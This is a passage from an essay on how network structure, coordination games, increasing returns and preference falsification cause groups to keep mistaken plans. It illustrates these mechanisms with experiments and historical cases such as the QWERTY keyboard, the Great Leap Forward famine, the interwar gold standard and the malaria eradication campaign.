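International policy seems to closely match the conditions that favour sparse networks (few actors, little data per round and a small difference between the options), though these may be unusual for clinical researchers with thousands of patients. There are only about two hundred governments. Each runs one version of a policy at a time and may wait years for a result that could be due to the weather or the business cycle. Still, Rosenstock and colleagues are right that a group usually can't tell in advance whether its problem meets these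 conditions. For instance, the group is still trying to find out how much the options differ.

A better remedy than withholding results may be for some people to test the option they don't currently favour. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, the cycle does better than the complete network when agents try the apparently worse option 5% of the time, but worse when they try it 35% of the time. If somebody is always testing the alternative, the others can safely hear all the results.

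Whoever tests an unpromising option bears the burden alone, while everyone benefits from the answer. People acting on their own may therefore test too little, as Zollman notes in his review. This is an ordinary coordination failure, and a group that agreed to share the burden of such trials would make fewer mistakes than one without such an agreement. The group would also have to avoid interfering with the trials once they were running, which Sah and Stiglitz doubted a central authority could do.

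### Searching a rugged landscape

In Zollman's model, bad luck misleads people about which option is better. A group can also get stuck because nobody looks for a better solution, even when everyone knows exactly how good the known ones are.

On a map of possible solutions, the height of the ground can represent how well each solution works. If the map has a single hill, anyone who keeps walking uphill will reach the top. A rugged map has many hills of different heights, and a walker who can see only the ground nearby will stop at the top of whichever hill they started on. Lazer and Friedman, in *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, simulated searchers on such maps, with the less successful copying the more successful. On complex problems, the networks that spread information fastest did better at first but worse in the long run.

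A made-up example shows why. Ten walkers start at random places, each with a 20% chance of starting on the slopes of the highest hill. If they climb alone, the chance that at least one of them reaches its top is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and the others can join them afterwards. If everyone instead joins whoever is highest after the first few minutes, they abandon all the other hills before reaching the top. In the worst case, early height doesn't predict how high a hill goes, and the chance of ending up on the highest one falls to 20%.

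What group members share matters, as well as how many contacts they have. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) simulated groups of 16 agents with different skills. Agents who copied adopted the solution of their most successful contact. Agents who collaborated kept their own solution and asked their contacts what next steps they could see from it. When agents only copied, groups connected in a line, with at most two contacts per agent, did better than groups in which every agent was connected to every other. The reverse was true when agents only collaborated. Compared with working alone, copying raised the average quality of solutions but made the group's best solution worse, because everybody ended up sharing whatever the best member had found.

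The effect of a network's density also depends on how its members copy one another. *What Makes Groups Successful?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, summarises research in which dense networks did better when members followed the most common solution, and sparser networks did better when members copied the most successful individual. A plausible explanation is that a new solution takes time to win a majority, so a group that follows the majority keeps several solutions in use for longer.

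### Experiments with people

The largest of the main experiments contradicted Lazer and Friedman. Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, ran 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a two-dimensional map for the spot with the highest reward. They concluded that the networks that spread information fastest did unambiguously better. (Zollman's review lists this study among those in which limiting information sometimes helped, which is hard to square with that conclusion.)

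Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, found the opposite with a different task. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, the players were 144 students at the University of Montpellier. They played in groups of six, and each player had 72 attempts to improve a virtual remedy against a virus by combining three ingredients at a time. Some combinations unlocked a new ingredient, which led to better combinations and further new ingredients. There were two such paths, A and B, and nobody could get beyond the third step on either path without the third ingredient from the other.

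The two kinds of group performed very differently. In half of the groups, each player saw the other five players' remedies after every attempt. The other groups were split into three pairs, and players saw only their partner's remedies, but from the 36th attempt individuals occasionally moved between pairs.

| Reached the third ingredient on | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
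| Path A | 50% | 92% |
| Path B | 33% | 67% |
| Both paths | 0% | 58% |

The 144 students formed 12 groups of each kind, so the bottom row compares none out of 12 with seven out of 12. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than 1% of the time. The fully connected groups led early on, but on average they found their best remedy after only 35 attempts and then stopped improving. They were free to try the other path, but its first steps gave worse results than the remedy they already had. Five of the partly connected groups also failed, and in three of those, all three pairs had happened to take the same path.

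Derex and Boyd attribute the disagreement with Mason and Watts to the tasks. On Mason and Watts's map, a player stuck on a low hill could jump anywhere and might land on a higher one. In the remedy task, a player who had taken path A couldn't reach the later steps of path B in one jump. This explanation is reasonable, but it means Derex and Boyd chose a task in which groups could advance only by combining two lines of work. They also made it very easy to learn someone else's discovery. Outside the laboratory, small isolated groups forget things, and Derex and Boyd expect the best arrangement to lie between isolation and full connection.

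A later experiment, Brackbill and Centola's *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020), used a more realistic task, data science competitions. They randomly assigned people to one of two teams working on the same problem, one in a network that spread information quickly and the other in a network that spread it slowly. They report that the slow networks significantly outperformed the fast ones in every trial. This supports Derex and Boyd's finding with a task that doesn't require players to combine two paths.

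Other experiments suggest ways to get some of the benefits of both close contact and independent work. In *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015), members of 16-person networks with dense clusters gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories. A group might therefore benefit from sharing data widely while its members interpret the data separately. The same three researchers varied the timing of contact in a 2018 study, whose abstract appears in Northeastern University's *Collective cognition*. Constant contact raised the average quality of solutions but lowered the quality of the best one, while occasional contact kept the benefits of influence.

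All of these groups were small, so the results may not apply to whole societies. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues argue in *Paradox of Diversity in the Collective Brain* that small groups such as corporate teams easily become too connected, whereas most people in a city or a country know so few of the others that more links generally help. Even sparse links can sustain more knowledge than any one person has. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports that the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers who live in scattered camps and exchange knowledge from time to time, use 32 medicinal plants, though no individual in the study knew all of them. For ordinary scientists and citizens around the world, then, the greater danger may still be too little contact. This reasoning doesn't extend to finance ministers and central bankers, who are few and all know what the others are doing.

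### Which problems favour close connection?

When a problem is easy, a dense network is no less accurate than a sparse one and much faster. Almost any trial of a vaccine that prevents nine in ten cases will show that it works, and a country that hears about it late loses lives without gaining anything from the delay. The case for fewer connections gets stronger as the options become harder to tell apart, and as progress depends more on combining lines of work that took years to develop.

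Even on a hard problem, sparse networks are more accurate but slower. In Rosenstock and colleagues' results for 100 scientists, the cycle took 1,957 more rounds than the complete network and lowered the chance of a permanent mistake by 0.88 percentage points. If a round of delay does as much harm as a round spent in error, the wait is worthwhile only when the mistake would last more than about 220,000 rounds (1,957/0.0088). Hardly any policy lasts that long. The gain in accuracy is larger in smaller groups facing harder problems, but in an emergency it would usually still be better to share everything and act.

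An early error also does more harm if it ends the search. If the harbour's skippers wrongly reject a new kind of net, they can try it again next season for the price of one net. But if they wrongly reject a protected breeding area, they may have to stop fishing there for ten years to discover the mistake, and nobody will volunteer to try again after a poor first attempt. Slow feedback makes this worse because the skippers must judge the area on a few catches, which vary by chance. A group that expects slow feedback has good reason to commit to a trial of fixed length before the first results come in, and to keep at least one alternative running elsewhere.

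All of this evidence concerns beliefs about how to reach a goal. The marbles had a true majority colour, the treatments had success rates, and every player in Montpellier wanted a higher score. If the skippers disagree about whether deckhands' incomes should count, there is no score that a better network could help them find. Moral minorities may sometimes need isolation, as the researcher with the new treatment did, so that their views survive until others are ready to listen, but none of these experiments tested this. Isolation also has a drawback. In several of the models that Zollman reviews, communities that trust their own members and distrust outsiders gradually split into opposed camps, and people in one camp then learn little from the other.

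## Why is a shared mistake hard to abandon?

Suppose the harbour's skippers find out about the eggs. They now know that their nets take the wrong fish and that a better net is on sale. They may still keep the old one, because a net is worth more to a skipper when the other boats use the same kind. Skippers lend one another spare panels, mend nets together and sell them to each other. Say that two skippers each gain 2 from their dealings if both use the old net, 3 if both use the new one, and nothing if their nets differ. Game theorists call this a coordination game. A skipper who switches alone gains nothing from these dealings, so either net can persist once everyone has it, even though all forty skippers would be better off with the new one.

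If each skipper deals equally with all the others, and a share x of them have changed nets, the new net earns him 3x on average and the old one earns him 2(1 − x). He earns more by changing only if 3x is greater than 2(1 − x), so more than 40% of the others must have changed too. If he changes alone, his earnings fall from 2 to nothing.

Suppose the harbour also fines anyone who uses the new net an amount s. A skipper then gains by changing only if 3x − s is greater than 2(1 − x), so the threshold rises to (2 + s)/5. A fine of 1 raises it from 40% to 60%. With a fine of 3, a skipper never gains by changing, even if every other skipper already has.

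The skippers don't need to be unanimous to escape. Without a penalty, it would be enough for 17 of the 40 to promise one another to change. Each would find that 16 of the other 39, or 41%, had also changed, so none of the 17 would gain by going back alone, and the remaining 23 would do best to follow. In the first season, each of the 17 would earn about 1.2 instead of 2. With a penalty of 1, the promise would need 25 skippers. Even after everyone had changed, each would earn 3 − 1 = 2, the same as before, so they would also have to repeal the penalty to be better off.

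### Waiting for chance departures

Even if nobody organises such a promise, enough skippers might happen to change at the same time. Kandori, Mailath and Rob modelled this in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993). Players in the model usually move to whichever choice is currently doing better, but now and then one of them does something else, by mistake or as an experiment. These departures usually change nothing, but very occasionally enough of them coincide to carry the group past the threshold, and then everyone else follows.

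Suppose each skipper has a 5% chance of trying the new net in any year, and goes back to the old one the next year if too few others have joined him. When every skipper deals with every other, the wait for enough of them to switch at the same time grows steeply with the size of the group.

| Skippers in the harbour | Fewest who must change in the same year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | about 1,000 years |
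| 20 | 8 | about 350,000 years |
| 40 | 16 | about 33 billion years |

The survey *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) gives the general rule. If each of N people departs from the common choice with a small probability ε, and the threshold for switching is a share q of the others, the expected wait before the group abandons that choice grows roughly as (1/ε)^(q(N − 1)).

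Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, showed that change can come much faster if people deal only with a few neighbours. Suppose the forty boats are in a ring and each skipper deals only with the boats on either side. A skipper with one neighbour using each net earns an average of 1.5 from the new net and 1 from the old, so he changes. If two neighbouring skippers try the new net in the same year, each has a companion and keeps it, and the boats next to them change the year after. With a 5% chance that a skipper tries the new net each year, this will happen about once in 11 years. The new net then takes about 19 more years to spread around the ring, so the whole harbour would switch in about 30 years instead of 33 billion.

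A new convention can spread slowly even when each person has few contacts, if those contacts are scattered. Montanari and Saberi (2010), in *The spread of innovations in social networks*, found that new conventions spread much more slowly through networks with many long-range links than through local ones. A virus does the reverse, because a single contact can be enough to infect someone. Suppose each skipper deals with three others scattered at random around the coast. One convert among the three is only 33%, which is below the threshold for switching, and two converts are unlikely to share a contact. In a random network like this, the time a new convention takes to spread can grow exponentially with the number of people, unless the convention has a large enough advantage.

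Zollman's sparse networks helped a group discover which option was better. Everyone in the ring already knows which option is better, and the local ties help them act on it. Both results give some reason to worry about a world where every finance ministry watches every other.

### When the safer plan wins

Local ties don't always lead to good plans. In these models, chance departures favour the risk-dominant plan, the one to choose if you think others are equally likely to pick either. The new net is better, and it is also risk-dominant because its threshold is below 50%. But a penalty of just over 0.5 would raise the threshold above 50% and make the old net risk-dominant. Two neighbours on the ring who tried the new net would then soon go back. If the whole harbour had already changed, two neighbours who returned to the old net would lead the rest to follow.

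A shared mistake can be hard to abandon even without any penalty. In an example that Weidenholzer uses, the worse plan yields 3 when others follow it too and 2 when they don't, while the better plan yields 4 when others follow it and nothing when they don't. Someone who expects the others to split evenly therefore does better with the worse plan, which yields 2.5 on average, compared with 2 for the better one. Leaving the worse plan makes sense only if more than 60% of the others leave it, but leaving the better plan makes sense once more than 40% do. A group that starts with the better plan is therefore more likely to lose it by chance than to regain it.

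A small experiment by Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus (1998), *Coordination and local interaction*, supports this. People repeatedly played a three-player game with a better plan and a risk-dominant one. Those in fixed groups quickly settled on the better plan, but those who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one. In the experiments in *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, the size of the neighbourhood around the circle made no difference in the long run.

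The prediction also depends on who makes the departures. Weidenholzer describes a group of 101 people in which 40 departures would move the group from the better plan to the safer one, and 60 would move it back. If people on the safer plan are dissatisfied, they may experiment more, so that one departure from the better plan is as rare as two from the safer one. The 40 departures then count as 80, which is more than 60, and the group ends up on the better plan. This is encouraging if people know they are doing badly, but skippers who believe in the size rule aren't dissatisfied with it and have no reason to experiment more.

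Weidenholzer also reviews models in which people can move away. Those who prefer the better plan move to places where others already follow it, and the places with the worse plan empty out. Anyone who can't move is stuck with the worse plan. Groups can also reach the better plan by copying whoever is most successful, but only if they can see someone succeeding with it. Moving and copying both require a place where people do things differently, and hypercoordination removes such places.

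### Increasing returns

In the coordination game, the two nets don't change in quality. Many technologies, however, improve as more people use them, because manufacturers learn from experience or each new user makes the product more useful to the rest. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models what happens when two such technologies compete.

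A simplified version has two engines, A and B, and buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them value A at 10 and B at 7, and the other half have the opposite preference. Every earlier sale of an engine adds 1 to its value for everyone. At first, each buyer chooses their favourite, so the lead changes by chance. But once A is ahead by four sales, even a buyer who prefers B does better with A (7 + 4 = 11 against 10, counting A's lead), and everyone after that chooses A too. On average, one of the engines reaches a four-sale lead after 16 buyers.

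A may be the wrong winner, because B might have improved faster if more people had bought it. The first 16 buyers considered only what each engine offered them at the time, and nobody will now find out whether B would have done better. A government that wants to help B must act early. Once A leads by 100 sales, even a buyer who prefers B will choose it only with a subsidy of more than 97. Arthur concluded that standard taxes and subsidies can't easily undo this kind of lock-in, and that expectations about what later buyers will choose can make it worse.

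The result depends on the benefits continuing to grow. If earlier sales could never add more than 2 to an engine's value, buyers who preferred B would keep buying it, and both engines would survive.

### Did the wrong keyboard win?

The best-known case of a bad standard that persists is QWERTY, the layout of most English-language keyboards. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his early typewriter to stop its metal arms from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival typewriters with other mechanisms didn't need the layout. One alternative layout, the "Ideal" keyboard, had a home row of ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words.

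David thought touch typing made QWERTY the standard. It arrived in the late 1880s, and people learned it on QWERTY from the start. Typists then had reason to learn the layout most offices owned, and offices had reason to buy the machines most typists could use. Retraining typists was expensive but changing keyboards was cheap, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without metal arms began to offer QWERTY too. David blamed competition, rather than the state or a conspiracy, for driving the industry to standardise too early on the wrong system, and said decentralised decisions had been enough to keep it there.

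David's claim that QWERTY was the wrong system relied partly on US Navy tests in the 1940s of a layout patented by August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey. Output reportedly rose by about 74% (Library of Congress, 2023). According to David, the gain would have repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. But Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. In a text reposted on Yarchive, Margolis notes that the Navy measured the Dvorak typists' improvement from their first day to their last, but measured the QWERTY typists' improvement from the average of their first four days to the average of their last four. This averaging makes the QWERTY group's improvement look smaller than it was. Another reason for caution is that Dvorak was the Navy's efficiency expert at the time. In 1956, the US government tested his layout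 for its own typewriters and decided to stay with QWERTY.

The ten-day figure is also hard to reconcile with David's explanation. He argued that a firm had little incentive to retrain its typists because they could take the new skill to another employer. But if retraining paid for itself in ten days, a firm would profit even from a typist who left after a month. Employers everywhere may have overlooked an easy gain, but it seems more likely that the gain was much smaller than the Navy reported.

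Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as AZERTY, were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs and the technical problems they faced. That might be true of early typewriters, but it doesn't show that the layout suits computers, which have no metal arms to jam.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as lock-in. An article on path dependence hosted by FindLaw reserves the term for cases where people know of a better alternative and could switch to it at little cost. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David (1997) objected that Liebowitz and Margolis's interpretation of lock-in was of limited use for studying history and could mislead policymakers. The strict test is useful for asking whether a market has overlooked an easy improvement, but it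 is a poor test for hypercoordination because it excludes mistakes that nobody has noticed and mistakes that have become expensive to correct.

QWERTY is therefore weak evidence that seriously inferior standards persist. It is also easy to abandon, since a typist with her own machine can change layout without asking anyone. Railways are more like the harbour's nets. *Path Dependence*, an entry in an encyclopedia of economic history, explains that a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more connecting lines use it. A line that changed its gauge alone would have to unload every wagon at the junction, however good the new gauge was.

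### When doubters keep quiet

A plan can also survive because people pretend to support it. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification and set out the theory in his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). People who doubt a plan hide their doubts to avoid punishment or disapproval. Each then hears only praise for the plan, concludes that the others believe in it, and has even more reason to keep quiet. This differs from the information cascades described earlier, where people couldn't see one another's marbles, because here the doubters deliberately hide what they think.

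Suppose ten skippers all privately doubt the size rule, and each will say so once enough of the others have. Two of them need to hear one other person first, and the remaining eight need to hear two, three, and so on up to nine, respectively. Nobody is willing to go first, so the rule appears to have unanimous support. Then, after a terrible week, one of the two boldest skippers stops caring what anyone thinks and speaks up. That is enough for the other bold skipper to speak, the two of them are enough for the third, and by the end of the meeting all ten have denounced the rule.

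If the third skipper needed to hear three people instead of two, the same terrible week would produce two dissenters and eight people who say nothing. Before the meeting, this group would have looked exactly like the first, and even an honest secret poll would have found ten doubters in each. Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone.

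This is a reason not to assume that a hypercoordinated order will last just because nobody opposes it. Such an order can still last, since the second group could stay quiet for decades, and surveillance by advanced AI might silence the first dissenter before anyone heard her. A collapse may also replace one pretence with another, because any remaining sincere supporters of the rule will now keep quiet.

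Preference falsification also makes mistakes harder to notice. A skipper who finds fewer young fish in his nets may not mention it if the remark would sound like an attack on the rule. Forty skippers could each have some of the evidence without any of them having enough to be sure.

### What a joint decision can and can't undo

A joint decision to switch would remove some of these causes of lock-in but not others.

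| What keeps people in the plan | Does it need an enforcer? | Would a joint decision to switch end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who leaves alone matches nobody | No | Yes |
| The established option has improved with use | No | Partly, but the new option still has to be developed |
| People have skills or equipment that only suit the plan | No | No, they must still pay to replace them |
| Doubters hide their views | No, disapproval is enough | Yes, but they may not dare to propose it |
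| Leavers face formal penalties | Yes | Only if the decision also ends the penalties |
| Nobody has noticed the mistake | No | No, because nobody would propose it |

More coordination helps most with simple matching problems. In September 1967, Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right overnight. Drivers could not have made that change safely one at a time, but a central authority with good publicity made it almost routine.

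Agreement among only some of the people involved is less reliable. Newton and Angus studied networks in which small local groups can change their behaviour together, and found that this can speed up the move to a better convention but can also greatly slow it. A plausible reason for the slowdown is that a few neighbours who have just adopted the new convention can agree to go back. In some networks, the effect abruptly switches from slowing the move to speeding it up once the new convention is good enough compared with the old one.

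Whether penalties can stop a group from abandoning a mistaken plan depends on who imposes them. If the members punish one another, as in Alexander's country of electric shocks, the penalties end when everyone switches together. The harbour's inspectors are no obstacle either if they work for the skippers and the skippers vote to repeal the rule. But an enforcer with its own income and its own reasons to keep the plan can ignore the vote. Treaties often include exit clauses partly so that a member who wants to leave doesn't need everyone else's consent.

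When members hide their doubts, a group needs a different way to vote. If the ten skippers vote by show of hands, the rule passes unanimously, but a secret ballot would defeat it ten to nothing without anyone having to be the first to object.

Even a successful joint switch leaves nobody using the old method for comparison. If all forty boats change nets on the same night and the new net also has a hidden flaw, the harbour has replaced one shared mistake with another. Letting 17 boats go first would give both groups a season's results to compare, but everyone would have a bad season. That may well be worthwhile for fishing nets, but it would be absurd for traffic, since one day of mixed driving would kill people and teach them nothing.

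## What do past cases of coordinated error show?

Large groups have sometimes kept to a mistaken plan for years. The Chinese state imposed the Great Leap Forward on its people. Governments between the world wars kept to the gold standard by common consent, and an international agency led the campaign to eradicate malaria. Comparing these cases helps to show whether a shared mistake can last without coercion.

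### The Great Leap Forward

Mao Zedong's government began the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to turn China from a farming country into an industrial power within a few years. The plan depended on grain, which the state took from the villages to feed city workers, pay for foreign machinery and build a reserve against bad harvests.

Villagers had almost no way to stay out of the plan. By the end of the 1950s, the state had abolished private farmland and banned private stores of grain and private markets. Peasants ate in communal kitchens and could not move elsewhere, so a village whose grain ran out depended entirely on the government.

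The state fixed in advance how much grain each region had to hand over. It aimed to take everything beyond what peasants needed to eat and sow, and it estimated this surplus from earlier harvests. Officials often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so they relied on figures at least two years old. If the new harvest fell short of the forecast, villages still had to deliver the full amount.

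Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) explain in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* why ignoring the current harvest made some sense. Local officials sometimes under-reported a harvest to keep grain for their villages or themselves, and sometimes over-reported it to win promotion. A fixed quota gave them less reason to lie. But if the government's audits missed an exaggerated report, the government raised the quota in later years. Officials who doubted the figures had strong reasons to hide their doubts, a case of the preference falsification that Kuran described. In the 19 provinces studied, the state's share of the harvest rose from 15% in 1957 to 24% in 1959.

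Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, was the only top leader known to have warned of famine. He did so at a party meeting in Lushan in July 1959. Many of his colleagues did not believe that harvests had fallen, and argued that any fall was due to lax enforcement of the collective system. They made the same mistake as the skippers who see their catches fall and call for stricter inspection. Mao had Peng dismissed, and officials ignored his warning when they set that autumn's quotas.

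In 1957, Mao had told party members not to repeat "Stalin's mistake" of taking too much grain, which he thought had turned Soviet peasants against their government. Knowing about the Soviet failure did little to help China's leaders, because they refused to believe they were repeating it.

Deaths in China's famine peaked in the spring of 1960, and the government began a systematic response only that summer. It sent workers from the cities back to the farms. It also let households cook for themselves again and grow sweet potatoes for their own use. In 1961, it ended the famine by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside. The shipments used up thirty million tons of reserves, and China began to import more grain than it exported.

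Estimates of the number of deaths range from 16.5 million to 45 million, nearly all of them in the countryside.

### Why the best farmland had the most deaths

Meng and colleagues estimate that in 1959 China's villages kept enough grain for an average of 2,329 calories per person per day, almost three times the 804 needed to prevent mass deaths. Bad harvests and heavy procurement therefore don't fully explain the famine, and some places must have had far less grain than the average.

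Meng and colleagues compared death rates across Chinese provinces. They distrusted the official harvest figures for the Great Leap Forward, so they estimated each province's harvest from its weather, soil, land area and rural population, based on how these factors related to output in other years. Provinces that grew more grain per person had higher death rates during the famine, but not in normal years.

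In a separate test that also avoided the official death figures, Meng and colleagues used the 1990 census to count the survivors from each birth year in 511 counties. Counties with good conditions for growing grain had unusually few survivors born around the time of the famine. The more productive provinces were, if anything, less zealous in carrying out the Leap's policies, so political zeal doesn't explain the pattern.

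Meng and colleagues explain the pattern with an example of two farming regions and a city that each need 100 tons of grain to survive. The state expects a bad harvest one year in five and sets fixed quotas that would leave each with 134 tons on average.

| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | gives 106 | gives 29 | receives 134 |
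| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

A bad year cuts both harvests by 20%, so the richer region loses 50 tons and the poorer one only 34. Since the quotas stay the same, the richer region is left with less than it needs, even though the two regions together still have 201 tons, just over the 200 they need. If the state had waited for the harvest and split all 336 tons equally three ways, each share would have been 112 tons and nobody would have starved.

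Meng and colleagues estimated how death rates rose with the gap between the expected and actual harvests, then calculated how many people would have died if there had been no gap. By this rough calculation, the inflexible quotas account for 32–43% of the famine deaths. The figure includes deaths from both excessive procurement and slow relief, because the two can't be separated in the data. That leaves more than half of the deaths to other causes. Meng and colleagues mention the transfer of farm labour to industry and the loss of peasants' right to leave their commune, which may have weakened their incentive to work.

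### Scott's four conditions

James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), looked for what such disasters have in common. He named four conditions:

1. The state reorganises society so that officials can easily count and control it, which Scott calls making it "legible".
2. Planners have a sweeping confidence in scientific progress and rational design, which he calls high modernism.
3. An authoritarian state is willing and able to force the design on people.
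4. Society is too weak to resist.

In a passage quoted on the website of Nat Eliason, Scott calls all four necessary for a "full-fledged disaster".

During the Great Leap Forward, communes and quotas gave officials a simple picture of the countryside. Leaders were sure the new system would raise output, and the state had removed the markets and private stores that could have protected villagers from its errors. The officials' picture was also out of date, so the state had great control over a countryside it understood poorly.

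*A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* objects that Scott's list treats the authoritarian state as one of four elements when it is the main culprit, like listing a committed arsonist alongside dry weather, overgrown brush and strong winds as the elements of a wildfire. Scott partly agrees. In his chapter *Authoritarian High Modernism*, he writes that utopian hopes are not dangerous in themselves, but go wrong when rulers have no commitment to democracy or civil rights, and brutally wrong when society can't resist.

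China's later history suggests that a plan's margin for error also matters, because a large margin can keep a bad forecast from killing people. After the famine, China still had an authoritarian government and much the same quota system, but by 1965 the state was taking only about 10% of the harvest. According to Meng and colleagues, the lower quotas may help explain why China had no further famines, along with the end of the Leap's extreme policies and the absence of another equally large fall in output. They argue that while quotas were still fixed in advance, taking less was the only policy available to prevent another famine.

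### The gold standard

Governments that restored the gold standard in the 1920s wanted money that people could trust, after several countries had suffered severe inflation. Each promised to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold, which also fixed the exchange rates between the currencies.

These promises helped spread deflation, a general fall in prices. Suppose a central bank must hold gold worth 40% of the money it issues, and it holds 40 units of gold and has issued 100 units of money. If 4 units of gold go abroad, it must cut the money supply to 90. Interest rates rise, people spend less and prices fall. Since wages fall more slowly than prices, hiring workers becomes less profitable and firms produce less. People then buy fewer foreign goods, so the slump spreads to other countries, which can't print money in response without risking their own gold.

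A government can escape by devaluing, which means raising the price of gold in its own currency. If this bank doubles the price, its remaining 36 units of gold are worth 72 and can support 180 units of money.

No international authority stopped governments from leaving the gold standard. Many were held back by the memory of inflation. The French had been through repeated currency crises between 1922 and 1926, and neither the public nor politicians would consider devaluation before 1936. Britain had returned to gold at the pre-war rate in 1925 with little debate, and John Maynard Keynes was among the few who objected. Most governments that left gold did so because of a financial crisis or because others had left. Britain abandoned it during the crisis of September 1931, and the Scandinavian countries soon followed. Belgium devalued in 1935, and by 1936 every country had done so.

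Countries left the gold standard at different times, so economists could compare them. *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s* (Eichengreen and Sachs, 1984) covers ten European economies between 1929 and 1935. Industrial output in France, the Netherlands and Belgium was still below its 1929 level in 1935, while the countries that devalued early had grown much faster. The table uses the paper's fitted lines to compare a country that kept its currency's full gold value with one that cut it by 41%, as Britain did.

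| Predicted change, 1929–35 | Kept its full gold value | Devalued by 41% |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial output | −15% | +13% |
| Export volume | −36% | −5% |
| Wages relative to wholesale prices | +38% | +11% |
| Central bank's interest rate | −0.8 points | −2.4 points |
| Gold reserves | −40% | +34% |

Differences in devaluation account for more than half of the variation in output, though with only ten countries the exact figures are uncertain. The result for wages is weaker than the others and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

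Eichengreen and Sachs argue that devaluation led to recovery, rather than recovery making it easier to devalue. They say that devaluation came first in every case, and point out that the fast-growing countries were gaining gold, so growth can't have forced them off the gold standard. They also argue that the decision to devalue depended largely on a country's experience in the 1920s, before the slump began. This last argument is helpful but not conclusive, because a country that had suffered severe inflation may have differed in other ways that slowed its recovery.

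Staying on gold may not have been a mistake for every country. *Borchardt Hypothesis* describes a long dispute over Germany, where the slump helped to destroy the Weimar Republic. The older view was that Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's policy choices were to blame, but the historian Knut Borchardt argued in 1979 that Brüning had almost no room for manoeuvre. If Borchardt was right, Germany's problem was the difficulty of leaving gold rather than a failure to see the alternative.

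### Would more coordination have helped?

A country that left the gold standard and devalued alone usually did better, unlike a skipper in the harbour, who loses money if he changes his net alone. The country's neighbours did worse because they lost exports to the cheaper currency and also lost gold, which put more pressure on them to shrink their money supplies.

Eichengreen and Sachs regretted that countries had left the gold standard one at a time. In their model, if all countries devalue together and issue more money in proportion, interest rates fall and output rises everywhere. Instead, each devaluation made investors wonder which country would be next. Investors and central banks sold foreign currencies for gold, which added to the deflation. The trade barriers of the 1930s were a plainer coordination failure, since a general round of tariff increases was likely to leave all countries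 worse off.

The best outcome would have needed more coordination, but on a policy other than staying on gold. It's hard to see how governments could have agreed on one in 1931. France would not consider devaluation for another five years, so a rule requiring general consent to leave gold would probably have kept Britain on it longer. The countries that left early harmed their neighbours, but also gave them evidence that leaving worked.

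That evidence was slow to persuade people. France devalued about five years after Britain, which matches the correction time assumed in the ten-state example, though a single case can't confirm that assumption. The comparison was also temporary. Eichengreen and Sachs ended their study in 1935 partly because, a year later, no country was left on gold to compare with the others. If every government had left gold on the same day in 1931, later economists would have found it much harder to tell whether devaluation had caused the recovery or the slump had ended on its own.

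### The Global Malaria Eradication Programme

In the early twentieth century, some malaria experts wanted large campaigns against mosquitoes, while others preferred slow local work on treatment and sanitation. The insecticide DDT seemed to settle the disagreement in the 1940s. A coat of it on the inside walls of a house killed mosquitoes for at least six months, and in early trials malaria did not always come back when the spraying stopped. But by 1951 some mosquitoes in Greece were resistant to DDT, so its supporters argued that the world should act before it stopped working. In 1955, the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), approved a campaign to end malaria transmission permanently within a limited time.

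The WHO had no power to make countries join the malaria eradication programme. Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso (2011), in *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*, note that the Assembly even rejected a draft that would have made the WHO the "directing and coordinating authority". Much of the pressure to join came from funding instead. The United States supplied more than 85% of the WHO's special malaria account, and international funds were available only to countries that adopted both the goal and the methods set by a WHO expert committee.

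The main method was to spray every house in the malarial areas. A regional director of UNICEF, the UN children's fund, said the schedule was four or five years of campaigning followed by three of consolidation. Campaigns stopped draining the marshes where mosquitoes bred, and at first the planners considered even antimalarial drugs unnecessary. They believed they already knew enough to do without further research. Experienced malaria scientists tended to adapt the plan to local conditions, so the WHO trained new, preferably young ones who would follow it. *Setting targets for HIV/AIDS* attributes this standardisation to the urgency created by the campaign's humanitarian appeal.

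Some people saw the weaknesses from the start. Delegates at the 1955 Assembly objected that nobody knew how to deal with malaria in tropical Africa, and the programme left out much of the region. In the late 1950s, reports came from Venezuela and Thailand that chloroquine, an important malaria drug, had failed to cure patients. Tests confirmed resistance in 1960, but the campaign still expected spraying to end transmission. It acknowledged "problem areas" only in the mid-1960s, after researchers confirmed that mosquitoes in southern Mexico were avoiding the insecticide.

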